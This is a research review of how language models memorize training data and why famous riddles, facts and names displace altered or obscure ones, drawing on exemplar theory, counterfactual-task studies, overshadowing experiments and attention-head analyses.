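By this estimate, a large language model can memorize very little of its training text. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text. If their estimate holds at that size, the model can store about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits per token. Repetition is an obvious basis for selecting what to memorize. Storing a riddle takes about the same space whether the training text contains it once or 1,000 times, but with 1,000 copies, the stored riddle lowers the training loss on every copy. This argument comes from the arithmetic of training,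 not from Morris and colleagues, who carefully removed duplicates from their text. Their experiments therefore show how a model handles a typical passage, and it handles famous ones differently.

### A formula from psychology

When a new case resembles both a famous case and a rare one that an AI model or a person has stored, which stored case decides the answer? Psychologists have a precise theory of judgments that rest entirely on stored cases. In *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, Medin and Schaffer (1978) proposed that people classify a new thing by comparing it with particular things they remember, without using a rule or an average. Robert Nosofsky later generalized their theory. In this literature, an exemplar is any stored case, famous or not.

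In Nosofsky's version, which *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* sets out, each stored case attracts the new one with

weight = N × e^(−c × d)

where N is how often the person has met the stored case, d is its distance from the new case, and c is the person's sensitivity to differences. The chance of a particular answer is the total weight of the stored cases with that answer, divided by the total weight of all of them.

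Suppose someone has seen a famous case 1,000 times and an exact match for a new case once, and the two have different answers. The famous case is at distance 1 from the new case, and the exact match is at distance 0. The exact match always has a weight of 1, because e⁰ = 1.

| Sensitivity c | Weight of famous case | Weight of exact match | Famous case's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 49.8 | 1 | 98% |
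| 5 | 6.7 | 1 | 87% |
| 6.9 | 1.0 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.045 | 1 | 4% |

The famous answer and the correct one are equally likely when 1,000 × e^(−c) = 1, which gives a sensitivity of c = ln 1000, or about 6.9. A person with lower sensitivity will usually give the famous answer, even though they have seen the exact case before. Seeing the famous case a million times instead of 1,000 would only double this threshold, to 13.8. Halving the distance between the two cases would also double it, so a smaller edit to a famous case can be as misleading as a thousandfold increase in sightings.

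Distance also depends on what the person attends to. *Model-based fMRI reveals dissimilarity processes underlying base rate neglect* describes the usual version of the model, in which the distance is a weighted sum of the differences on each feature, with attention weights that add up to 1. Suppose the surgeon riddle has ten features and the altered version differs in only one, the surgeon's sex. With equal attention to all ten, the distance is 0.1, and at c = 10 the 1,000 copies of the old riddle get 99.7% of the weight. If all the attention goes to the surgeon's sex, the distance is 1 and their share falls to 4%.

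This example illustrates the logic of the error, not a measured law of language models. The distances and sensitivities are invented, and a language model has no setting called c. The example also makes the task easier than it usually is, because a model given an altered riddle has usually never seen an exact match. The old answer then competes with whatever the model can work out, and the formula does not cover that competition.

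Attention makes it harder to tell rules from stored cases. Nosofsky and Johansen showed that many results other psychologists had taken as evidence of rules could also come from stored cases, if people shift their attention between features. Someone who compares a new case with old ones on a single feature behaves just like someone who follows a rule about that feature. Tests of behavior can therefore show whether a model's answers follow a rule, but not whether the model contains one.

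### Chan and colleagues' test of weights and prompts

Suppose a red square and a red circle are both called "dax", and a blue circle is called "wug". Color alone explains all three names, so someone looking for the simplest rule will call a blue square "wug". But a blue square has as much in common with the red square as with the blue circle, so someone who compares whole examples could choose either name.

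*Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights* (Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) gave transformers tests of this form, with lists of numbers in place of shapes and colors. When a transformer had learned the examples during training, and so stored the information in its weights, it always followed the rule. When the examples were in the prompt, it split its answers evenly between the two names, as expected if it was comparing whole examples.

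Chan and colleagues also gave large language models a version of the task that used words for shapes and colors, with the examples in the prompt. A model with 70 billion parameters partly followed the rule, one with 7 billion followed it less, and one with 1 billion compared whole examples instead. But even a small transformer learned to follow rules in the prompt when they trained it on sequences where only the rule gave the right answer. They suggest that ordinary language provides similar training, and that only larger models benefit from it.

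The result for weights does not rule out the idea that models answer from memorized cases, though it seems to contradict it. One simple rule covered everything in Chan and colleagues' training data, which contained neither exceptions nor cases that were far more common than the rest. On Feldman's account, a learner has no need to memorize such data. The test also had no wrong answer, since nothing in the examples determines what a blue square is called. Chan and colleagues could not test knowledge in the weights of the large language models, because that would have meant retraining them on controlled data. Their experiment therefore shows that knowledge in weights can be rule-like, but not how a model stores a riddle that appears thousands of times in its training data.

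### Familiar tasks with altered rules

A model can also memorize the usual form of a task. In base 9, which has no digit 9, the sum 27 + 62 is 100. Seven plus two makes nine, so the solver writes 0 and carries 1, and with the carried 1 the next column also adds up to nine. Anyone who understands carrying can do this, but having memorized ordinary base-10 sums doesn't help.

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) altered the rules of 11 tasks this way, including addition, programming, chess and drawing. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and PaLM-2, all from early 2023. To check that a model understood the new rule, they also asked it an easier question, such as which number follows a given one in base 9.

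The models did worse under the altered rules, and in arithmetic some fell from nearly perfect accuracy to nearly zero. On most tasks they still beat chance, so some of what they had learned carried over to the new rules. In arithmetic, how common a rule is seems to have mattered more than how close it is to the usual one. All the models added better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to 10. With guitar chords, GPT-4 did best on the most popular alternative tuning, and on the others it generally did worse the further the tuning was from standard. Frequency and distance both affect the result, as in the exemplar formula, although Wu and colleagues did not fit one.

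Some altered tasks may be harder. Base 11 needs an extra digit, and a musician asked for the seventh note of a tune in an unusual key may first recall it in the usual key and then convert it, which adds a step. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that a model that needs the extra step is already relying on the familiar version. Showing GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap between familiar and altered addition problems but did not close it.

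The drawing task comes closest to exemplar substitution. Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write code that draws an object upside down or rotated, with a straight line at the top of the picture. GPT-4 put the line in the right place, so it apparently understood the instruction, but it often drew the object the usual way up, as it did with a house and a penguin.

Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum. When a task was easier for GPT-4 under the usual rules, because the numbers were shorter or the chords simpler, it was generally easier under the altered rules too. This would be surprising if the model had only stored answers to the usual version. But as the numbers grew longer, accuracy fell much more slowly in base 10 than in the other bases, which suggests that memory was helping in base 10.

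### Knights and knaves

Wu and colleagues didn't know what their models had read, so they could only infer what the models had memorized. Xie, Huang and colleagues controlled the training, using puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Suppose Ann says "At least one of us is a knave" and Ben says "Ann is a knave." If Ann were a knave, her statement would be true, which is impossible, so she is a knight and Ben is a knave. If Ann instead says "We are both knaves," she must be lying, and the answer is reversed.

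In *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024), they generated puzzles like this with two to eight people, and trained Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini on up to 1,000 puzzles of each size. Then they changed a statement in each puzzle so that the answer changed, and calculated

memorization score = (puzzles solved − puzzles solved both before and after the change) ÷ all puzzles

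This score resembles the trap rate, but it counts every failure on the altered puzzle, not only those where the model repeats the old answer. It reached about 50% on training puzzles with eight people, so the models had memorized a lot.

They had also learned to reason. Accuracy on new puzzles rose during training along with the memorization score, and practice with one number of people generally helped with other numbers. After training on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with answers but no working, GPT-4o-mini solved 52% of new ones, up from almost none. It can't have done this by memorizing puzzles, since there are about 10²⁴ different ones of that size.

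Both can rise together. In an invented example, a model at first solves 40 of 100 training puzzles, and still solves 20 of those after the puzzles are changed. Its memorization score is 20%, and half of its solutions fail after the change. Later it solves 95 puzzles, and 55 of those after the change. Its memorization score has doubled to 40%, but only 42% of its solutions now fail. Xie and colleagues found that as Llama3-8B memorized more puzzles, a smaller share of its solutions failed when the puzzles were changed.

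Llama3-8B improved even when every training answer gave at least one person the wrong role, perhaps because the rest of each answer was right. GPT-4o-mini did not improve when all its training answers were wrong, but it did when at most half were.

Accuracy fell to nearly zero when Xie and colleagues changed the puzzles to state that knights lie and knaves tell the truth. The reasoning is the same, except that the solver has to swap the two names at the end. Xie and colleagues suspect that the models are biased toward treating knights as honest and so don't apply the new definition. The training on hundreds of puzzles with honest knights could explain the drop equally well. Either way, a model can learn to reason about these puzzles and still fail to apply a plainly stated definition that contradicts what it has learned about knights.

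### Can a model go back to memorizing?

In the knights-and-knaves experiments, memorization and skill increased together. In other experiments, a network memorizes its training data first and learns the rule much later, which researchers call grokking. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* treats the outcome as depending on which happens faster, memorizing the data or learning the rule.

The order can also be reversed. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) trained transformers on sequences from a fixed number of Markov chains, random processes in which the current symbol sets the odds for the next one. A transformer can predict the next symbol by working out which training chain produced the sequence and using the odds it remembers for that chain, or by counting how often each symbol follows another in the sequence itself. Counting also works for new chains,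 whereas the first method treats a new chain as one of the old ones, much as a chatbot treats an altered riddle as the original.

With an intermediate number of training chains, the transformers first learned to count. As training continued, they gradually shifted toward recognizing the training chains, because this lowered the training loss further. This made their predictions for new chains worse. Continued training on a limited variety of cases can therefore shift a model from computing its answer from the input to matching the input to examples it has memorized.

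## Why do well-known facts displace obscure ones?

Language models know more about famous people and places than about obscure ones. In 2023, Kandpal and colleagues found that the models of that time answered a question more accurately when their training data contained more documents relevant to it. The same year, Mallen and colleagues tested models on PopQA, a set of questions they built about people and things of varying popularity, and found that accuracy rose with popularity. Researchers usually concluded that models did worse on obscure subjects because they lacked the capacity to store so many rare facts.

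Newer models don't all show the effect in the same way. *Beyond Questions* (2026) divides 600 subjects into three groups by popularity, using the number of statements about each one in the database Wikidata. It reports recall, the share of the reference facts that a model produces, and precision, the share of the model's statements that are correct:

| Model | Recall at low, middle and high popularity (%) | Precision at low, middle and high popularity (%) |
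|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 34, 34, 47 | 69, 64, 62 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35, 37, 47 | 37, 43, 48 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 9, 9, 9 | 46, 43, 43 |

GPT-5.4 produced more of the facts about famous subjects than about obscure ones, but a larger share of its statements about the famous subjects was wrong.

Measures such as page views and Wikidata entries only approximate how often a model's training data mentions a subject. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) counts these mentions directly, using the published training data of the OLMo models. It also asks two OLMo models how popular the subjects are. The models' judgments followed the counts more closely than popularity on Wikipedia.

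### Ignorance and displacement

A model that gets an obscure fact wrong may never have learned it, or it may have answered with a fact about something similar but more famous. Suppose someone asks where Michael Jordan, the computer scientist, went to college. Answering "the University of North Carolina" would be exemplar substitution, because the basketball player went there, whereas a model that names a random university probably never learned the answer.

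Two datasets from 2021, ShadowLink and AmbER, test whether software confuses obscure subjects with famous ones that share their names. Both were designed for earlier systems that link names to database entries or find documents about them. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) applies the idea to language models by having them write biographies for 500 names from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, each shared by 4.6 subjects on average. Every claim in such a biography can be true of someone with that name, even though no one person fits them all. In these cases the model mixes people together rather than replacing one with another, partly because a name alone doesn't specify which person the user means.

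Multiple-choice questions let testers change how famous the wrong options are while keeping the question and correct answer the same. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026) does this with three wrong options per question, measuring fame by Wikipedia page views. In one question, the small model DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose Marguerite of Valois over the correct but less famous Marie de' Medici. It gave Marguerite a probability of only 28%, though, barely above the 25% expected from a blind guess.

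These are some of the accuracy figures on questions from the dataset MuSiQue, in percent:

| Model | Random wrong options | Wrong options all more famous | Wrong options all less famous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 44.9 | 45.5 | 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.0 | 42.0 | 41.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.3 | 33.6 | 31.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.1 | 58.7 | 67.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8 | 55.4 | 64.6 |

Abdallah and colleagues conclude that models consistently prefer popular options, but famous wrong options did not hurt the three small models at all. The researchers suggest that a famous name unrelated to the question can be easy to rule out. Claude and Gemini lost 6 to 7 points, which would be better evidence of displacement if the reported figures were consistent. On questions where every wrong option was more famous than the correct one, Claude reportedly chose one of the two most famous options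 50.5% of the time and the correct answer 58.7% of the time. The correct answer is never among those two, so the percentages can't total more than 100%, but they total 109%. Gemini's figures have the same problem.

A further test separates displacement from ignorance. Abdallah and colleagues first asked five small models the questions without any options, then gave them the famous wrong options on just the questions they had answered correctly. The models now chose the right answer only about half the time, ranging from 34% for Gemma-2-9B to 65% for Phi-4. They evidently had the fact and still picked something else. But the researchers report no such figure for obscure wrong options, so some of the loss may come from the multiple-choice format, which small models often handle badly. (They also note that 99.8% of the errors went to a more famous option, but in this version of the test there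 was no other kind of wrong option to choose.)

### Is fame itself the attraction?

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) found the opposite pattern in questions about scientists. Every model made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one, which was the case in 61% of the questions. A GPT model on a high setting got 8% of these questions wrong, compared with 14% of the others. A Claude model on a low setting got 17% of them wrong, compared with 34% of the others.

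The paper attributes these errors to particular associations, such as the one between a scientist and an award or a university, which can override the condition in the prompt that should decide the answer. This seems more plausible than a general bias toward famous names. The college of Michael Jordan the basketball player displaces that of Michael Jordan the computer scientist because both colleges are associated with the same name. Nobody would expect a model to answer with a fact about Napoleon, even though he is more famous than either man.

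Fame can still be a useful clue for some questions. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) studies how models compare two things, for example by size. In most of its datasets, the more popular item is also the larger one well over half the time. For atoms, this is true only 24% of the time, because light elements such as hydrogen and carbon are the familiar ones. A model that learned to pick the more famous item would therefore do well on mountains and rivers but badly on atoms.

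### How one fact overshadows another

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, proposed that a well-known fact can displace an obscure one when the two share some wording and the well-known fact appears much more often in the training data. When a prompt asks for the obscure fact, the words that set it apart have too little influence, so the model gives the answer that usually goes with the shared words. The researchers call this *overshadowing*.

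Their follow-up, *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), illustrates the effect with "Happy New Year" and "Happy Groundhog Day". Both phrases start with "Happy", and the second word determines whether "Year" or "Day" should follow. If "Groundhog" loses its influence on the model's prediction, the model writes "Happy Groundhog Year". The training data contains no mistake, so cleaning it would not help.

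To measure the effect, they compare how often the model gives the popular answer to each prompt:

R = how often the rare prompt gets the popular answer ÷ how often the popular prompt gets it

Suppose a model continues "Happy New" with "Year" 90% of the time and "Happy Groundhog" with "Year" 45% of the time. The relative hallucination rate, R, is the second rate divided by the first, or 50%. If the distinguishing word ("New" or "Groundhog") had no effect, the model would write "Year" equally often after both, and R would be 100%. A higher R therefore means that the distinguishing word has less influence. Dividing by the first rate corrects for popular answers that the model never learned.

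Zhang and colleagues relate R to three quantities:

P = number of statements with the popular answer ÷ number with the rare answer

L = (shared tokens + distinguishing tokens) ÷ distinguishing tokens

S = number of parameters in the model

P is the relative popularity of the two pieces of knowledge, and L is their relative length. In the prompt "A famous singer in North Korea is", the researchers count "singer" as the one distinguishing token and the other six words as shared, so L is 7 divided by 1, or 7. Their example of a wrong answer is Kim Jong Un, whose name appears with North Korea far more often than any singer's. An altered riddle usually has a large L. For example, if it is 60 tokens long and only three reveal the change, L is 20.

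The distinguishing words may have so little influence because learning to use them barely improves the model's predictions during training. When P is 100, a model that always gives the popular answer is right 100 times out of 101, so using the distinguishing words improves its prediction on only one statement in 101. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) found that further training on new facts also reduced a model's attention to the key names in a question and made it rely too much on the surrounding words. Mixing in some familiar facts late in training largely reversed this.

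Zhang and colleagues offer a more formal explanation, which treats overshadowing as generalization that has gone too far. They derive an upper limit on a model's error on the popular facts:

error ≲ training error + 2μ × complexity + √(log(1/δ) ÷ 2m)

Here m is the number of popular statements, complexity measures how well the model could fit random noise, and μ is a factor that shrinks as L grows. The limit holds with probability 1 − δ. Increasing the number of popular statements or the amount of shared wording therefore lowers the limit. The researchers interpret this as the popular pattern generalizing better and spreading to cases where it doesn't belong. Their experiments show an effect in the same direction, but the limit applies only to errors on popular facts, so it doesn't imply that errors on rare facts must increase, or that they should increase with the logarithm of P.

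### The log-linear law

To vary P, L and S one at a time, the 2025 study trained models from scratch on sentences made of random tokens. Popular answers outnumbered rare ones by ratios from 2:1 to 100:1, and the models ranged from 160 million to 13 billion parameters. When varying one quantity, the researchers held the others constant, with P and L fixed at 5. In each case R rose along a roughly straight line when they plotted the quantity on a logarithmic scale. For popularity, the line is

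R(P) = α log(P ÷ Pc)

The constant α determines how steeply the line rises, and Pc is the value of P at which the line reaches zero. The lines for length and model size have the same form, each with its own pair of constants. Under this formula, going from 5:1 to 10:1 raises the error rate as much as going from 50:1 to 100:1.

Neither paper prints values for these constants. However, the 2024 paper gives error rates for Llama-2-7B after fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) on invented facts about where events took place. An ordinary least-squares line through its four results, which is not a fit that Zhang and colleagues made, has α = 23.56 and Pc = 0.0695, with logarithms to base 10. For a ratio of 50:1 it gives

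R = 23.56 × log(50 ÷ 0.0695) = 23.56 × 2.857 = 67.3%

The measured rate was 67.8%, and the other three points fit about as well:

| P | Measured R (%) | R on the fitted line (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51.2 | 50.8 |
| 25 | 59.4 | 60.2 |
| 50 | 67.8 | 67.3 |
| 100 | 74.4 | 74.4 |

On this line, each doubling of P adds about 7 percentage points. The line can't hold at all ratios, because it would pass 100% at about 1,200:1, and a famous riddle may well outnumber its altered versions by more than that. The exemplar formula from psychology predicts an S-shaped curve on the same scale, which is nearly straight in the middle and flattens toward 0% and 100%.

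Other results in the 2024 paper fit a logarithm less closely. On the same questions, GPT-J-6B's rate rose by 12 points when the ratio went from 25:1 to 50:1 but by 24 points when it went from 50:1 to 100:1, although both steps double the ratio. On sentences of random tokens, Llama-2-7B already had a rate of 78.5% at 10:1 and reached 100% at 100:1, so its line had to flatten. These rates are much higher than the ones plotted for random tokens in the 2025 study, which are mostly between 20% and 60%. A logarithm is a reasonable summary of the trend, but the constants depend heavily on the model and the training.

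The claim about size is the weakest of the three. In the 2024 tests on random tokens, Pythia models had average rates of 77% at 160 million parameters, 78% at 1.4 billion and 82% at 2.8 billion. At a ratio of 100:1, the smallest Pythia model had a higher rate than the largest, 96% compared with 93%. Models of 6 to 7 billion parameters averaged 89–91%, but they came from other families and differed in more than size.

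### Does the law hold for ordinary models?

Zhang and colleagues used the lines from their random-token experiments to predict error rates in models they fine-tuned on other tasks, such as the times and places of invented events, negation and simple logic. The average relative error was 8.0%, equivalent to missing an actual rate of 50% by four percentage points. That is impressive for such different material, but they had also set the ratios in this training data themselves.

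Zhang and colleagues' training data also differs from the case of a famous riddle. In one example with a ratio of 5:1, five unrelated events all have the answer "Dubai" and a sixth has "Istanbul". A model that answers "Dubai" to the sixth question has learned that "Dubai" is the usual answer to questions of this form, but it need not have confused the sixth event with any of the other five. Their arithmetic task comes closer to exemplar substitution. It includes many wordings of the fact that 8 is less than 11 and only a few of the fact that 9.8 is greater than 9.11, so the first fact is more familiar to the model.

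The amount of training was also small. The 2025 paper gives the size of its random-token dataset as 1.96 million tokens in one place and 19.6 million in another, whereas developers train models of 7 billion parameters on trillions. Nobody can simply apply the law to those models, because calculating P would require counting every way the training data expresses each fact, which Zhang and colleagues say isn't feasible for natural text.

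Researchers looked for overshadowing, in which well-known facts displace obscure ones, in an ordinary model, OLMo-7B, by searching its public training data for phrases. When asked for outstanding female AI scientists, OLMo included two men, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. By the researchers' count, the data mentioned male AI scientists 431 times and female ones not at all. When asked who was *not* a theoretical physicist known for the theory of relativity, the model answered with Albert Einstein. In that case, the popular version outnumbered the rare one by only 1.6 to 1. The researchers show five such prompts, which are enough to illustrate the error but far too few to fit a line.

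The evidence cited for larger models consists of single examples. When GPT-4o was asked how likely a dead cat placed in Schrödinger's box was to be alive on opening, it correctly answered 0%. When a longer prompt listed the contents of the box, starting with a dead cat and continuing with the radioactive material of the famous thought experiment, GPT-4o answered 50%, the canonical answer for a cat that starts out alive. DeepSeek-V3 named Kaplan as the author of a paper whose title begins with "Scaling Laws", but Kaplan wrote a different and much better-known paper on scaling laws. Both are clear cases of exemplar substitution, and the cat example fits the idea that the error is more likely when a prompt shares more text with the famous case. But one reply to each prompt can't establish how often the error occurs.

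### Facts that models store but can't retrieve

A famous fact can displace an obscure one only if the model has stored the obscure one, so it matters how many obscure facts models store. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Google Research, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One of these facts is that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

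They tested whether the model had stored a fact by giving it the Wikipedia text up to the point where the fact appears, usually about 100 words, and asking it to continue. In a second version, they replaced the last sentence with a question. The model had eight tries at each version, and they counted the fact as stored if more than half the tries at either version were right. They switched off thinking for this test to avoid counting facts the model had worked out rather than recalled.

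They then removed the text and asked four plain questions about each fact. For two of them, the answer was the item that comes later in the text (where did Oasis play its first gig?), and the other two were in reverse (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?). They count a fact as known only if the model gets more than half of its tries right on each of the four questions.

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but they failed to recall 26–34% of them without thinking and 11–12% with thinking. For weaker models, missing knowledge is still a large part of the problem. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the 1-billion-parameter model had not stored 85% of the facts, and the 27-billion-parameter model had not stored 23%.

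Popularity mattered mostly for recall. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. These are the results for Gemini 3 Pro without thinking:

| Facts | Stored (%) | Recalled, of those stored (%) | Stored and recalled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From popular pages | 99.5 | 84.6 | 84.2 |
| From obscure pages | 94.5 | 63.3 | 59.8 |

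The last column is the product of the other two, and popular facts are ahead there by about 24 points. If the model had stored the obscure facts as often as the popular ones but recalled them no better, the difference would still be about 21 points. So missing knowledge accounts for only about 3 of the 24 points.

That calculation takes the study's definitions at face value, and they favor this conclusion. A model counts as having stored a fact if it passes at least one of two tests, but it counts as knowing the fact only if it passes all four. Suppose the tests were independent and a model had a 95% chance of passing each one on a popular fact and 90% on an obscure one, with no difference between storage and recall. It would appear to have stored 99.8% of the popular facts and 99% of the obscure ones, but to know only 81% and 66%. The definitions alone can therefore turn a small difference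 in reliability into a tiny gap in storage and a large one in recall. Real tests of the same fact are not independent, so this example exaggerates the effect, but the definitions probably account for some of the 21 points.

Two other results support the distinction between storage and recall. With thinking, models built for it recalled 40–65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't otherwise recall, compared with at most 20% of the facts they hadn't stored. Nearly all the models did worse on reverse questions when they had to produce the answer, but these questions were no harder in multiple-choice form. GPT-5 recalled 83% of the stored facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse. A model that recognizes the right answer among plausible alternatives must have some record of the connection, even if it can't produce the answer unaided.

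### What remains of missing knowledge as an explanation?

For strong models and facts on Wikipedia, missing knowledge no longer seems to be the main reason for errors about obscure subjects. Calderon and Yona (2026) infer in *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, a summary for Google's research blog, that further progress may come less from larger models and more from better use of what models have already stored. The older explanation, that the model lacks the fact, still holds for small models and probably for much knowledge outside Wikipedia. Developers are likely to train models on even the least-viewed Wikipedia article, but less likely to train them on the minutes of a village council.

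The Google study doesn't show that famous facts block obscure ones. Its graders marked answers as correct, incorrect, partly correct or impossible to grade, so giving a fact about a related but more famous subject counted the same as any other mistake. A model may also fail to recall where Oasis first played because the question gives it less context than the original article did.

The overshadowing experiments have the reverse limitation. They show popular answers replacing rare ones, but Zhang and colleagues did not first check that the models had stored the rare statements. With one rare statement for every hundred popular ones, a model may never have learned the rare one properly, and may give the popular answer for that reason. The models had apparently stored at least some of the rare answers, since changing the method for selecting output words recovered more of them without further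 training.

A test combining the two methods could settle the question. Researchers would take obscure facts that a model can complete in their original context, ask for them without that context, and count how many of the wrong answers would be correct for a similar but better-known subject.

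## What happens inside a network when memory and input disagree?

A model can store an obscure fact but still answer with a famous one. Researchers have studied how a network selects between competing answers most closely in a simpler case, where the prompt contradicts a fact the model has memorized. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) gave models the statement "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital of Poland. A model can repeat "London" from the prompt or recall "Warsaw" from training.

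Neither answer is clearly wrong, because the prompt includes no instruction about whether to accept the false statement. With an altered riddle, though, the model should follow the prompt. So these experiments show how memory and the prompt compete, but an answer from memory isn't always an error.

### Two routes to an answer

A transformer represents each token as a vector and updates these vectors in a series of layers. Researchers call the values it computes along the way its *activations*. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that processes each token's vector separately. Both add their results to the vector:

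vector after the layer = vector before it + attention output + MLP output

After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a score for every token it could write next.

*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) summarizes earlier research that traced recall to two steps. MLPs in the early layers add related facts to the vector for a subject such as "Poland", and attention heads in later layers pass the relevant fact to the end of the prompt. Producing "London" is simpler, because some heads just copy words from earlier in the prompt.

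Every layer adds to the same vector, so researchers can convert that vector into scores for possible answers before the last layer and see which answer scores highest. They can do the same with the output of a single head. This method, called the *logit lens*, shows which parts of a network are associated with an answer. To find out whether a part affects the answer, researchers have to change it, for example by switching off a head, and run the model again. The probe that Vo and colleagues trained to detect a fifth leg showed only an association.

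### Heads that favor memory

Yu and colleagues paired 248 countries with one another's capitals to make nearly 63,000 prompts. They tested two families of open models, GPT-2 and Pythia, at sizes up to 2.8 billion parameters. Pythia's training text is public, so they could count how often each country and city appeared in it.

The models gave the memorized capital more often for countries that the training text mentions often. They were also less likely to repeat a well-known false capital, such as Beijing, than an obscure one, such as Palikir. As models got larger, they relied more on memory, first for the best-known countries and then for others. These are correlations, because Yu and colleagues did not vary the frequencies. Zhang and colleagues did vary them to test their overshadowing law.

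To find which attention heads influenced the model's choice, researchers measured how strongly each of the 384 heads in Pythia-1.4B favored the memorized capital or the false one in the prompt. One head in layer 15 favored the memorized capital. When they multiplied its output by −0.7, so that it counted against that capital, the model gave the false capital in 86% of cases, up from 26%. Memorized answers fell from 43% to 4%, and the country's frequency in the training data no longer made a difference.

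Increasing the share of memorized answers was harder. Strengthening the same head raised it only to 50%, perhaps because MLPs also supply memorized facts and scaling a head doesn't change the MLPs.

This head's output mostly promotes words related to geography, and the head does not control the use of memory in general. When Yu and colleagues made the same change and tested the model on CounterFact, a dataset of many kinds of facts, the model gave fewer memorized answers, but it also gave fewer answers from the prompt and more that were neither.

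### Recall by suppressing the copy

Ortu and colleagues tested GPT-2 small (117 million parameters) on 10,000 prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model continued with the false answer 96% of the time. When they applied the logit lens, the false answer scored higher than the true one after the fifth of the model's twelve layers, and attention contributed more to this lead than the MLPs did.

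Two heads in the last two layers accounted for about 70% of the push away from the false answer. They attended to the word "Google" and lowered its score, instead of raising the score of "Apple". When the researchers disabled both heads, the share of true answers fell from 4% to under 1%. When they multiplied these heads' attention to the false answer by five, the share of true answers rose to 50%. In Pythia-6.9B, the same change to three heads raised that share from 30% to 50%.

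If something similar happens with an altered riddle, the model could give the original riddle's answer because the network suppresses information from the prompt, without its memory of that answer becoming stronger. Nobody has shown this for riddles, though.

The true answer was also more frequent when the two answers were similar in meaning. For the most similar pairs, Pythia-6.9B gave the true answer almost 45% of the time. This resembles the role of distance in the exemplar formula, but Ortu and colleagues measured the similarity of the answers, not of the cases, and the result is only a correlation.

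### Do these findings hold for other prompts and models?

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced the main results of Ortu and colleagues for GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B. They also found that GPT-2 small's top answer was right for only 5,179 of the 10,000 facts in its dataset, although Ortu and colleagues had meant to include only facts that each model knew.

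More than half of the prompts were about cars or electronics, and many of the product names contained the maker's name, as in "Honda Aviator" or "Microsoft Office 2007". GPT-2 could therefore get the true answer from the prompt without recalling anything. In most other subject areas, GPT-2 still gave the false answer more often than the true one after the researchers strengthened the two heads.

Changing the prompt's wording helped about as much as changing the attention heads. When Dotsinski and colleagues turned the second sentence into a question, so that the model could not simply repeat the first, GPT-2 small gave the true answer in 50% of cases, up from 5%. Changing the heads while keeping the original wording gave 46%. In Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model, changing the most influential heads they could find raised true answers only from 15% to 22%. Either Llama's answer depends less on a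 few heads, or the logit lens misses the important ones.

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, repeated the experiment on capitals with 31 open models of up to 32 billion parameters and added five other kinds of fact. Larger models again tended to rely more on memory. The country's frequency had the expected effect in 17 of the models but made no difference in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. Both learned from far more text than Pythia, so they may have stored even rare capitals firmly. Alternatively, the frequency measure, which came from general word counts, may not match their training data.

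The small models appeared to favor the prompt partly because they had no memorized answer to compete with it. Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters could not identify who wrote any of the test books, even when the prompt contained no false statement.

Small changes to the prompt could also reverse the outcome. Replacing the question with the unfinished sentence "Of course, the capital of Poland is" changed Qwen3-14B's rate of memorized answers by 95 percentage points. Adding an irrelevant passage about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised Pythia-2.8B's use of the false answer from 29% to 93%, but often had the opposite effect in newer models. Results from one wording are therefore too little evidence to say that a model generally favors its memory or its prompt.

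### What chat training changes

Most of these experiments used base models, which have had no training in following instructions. Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, compared three small base models with their chat versions. They stated the same false facts either in one sentence or in a longer passage with supporting details, such as an account of the footballer Lionel Messi's career in basketball. These are the percentages of answers that followed the false statement:

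| Model | One sentence: base | One sentence: chat | Passage: base | Passage: chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5 | 26.3 | 98.3 | 95.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64.5 | 22.0 | 100.0 | 87.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0 | 36.9 | 99.7 | 99.2 |

Chat training made these models much more likely to override a brief false statement, which is usually desirable. But the same tendency would be harmful with an altered riddle, which often differs from the original by only a few words. The effect doesn't seem to be general, since Fouilhé and colleagues found that chat training increased reliance on memory in one version of Ministral-3 and reduced it in Qwen3.

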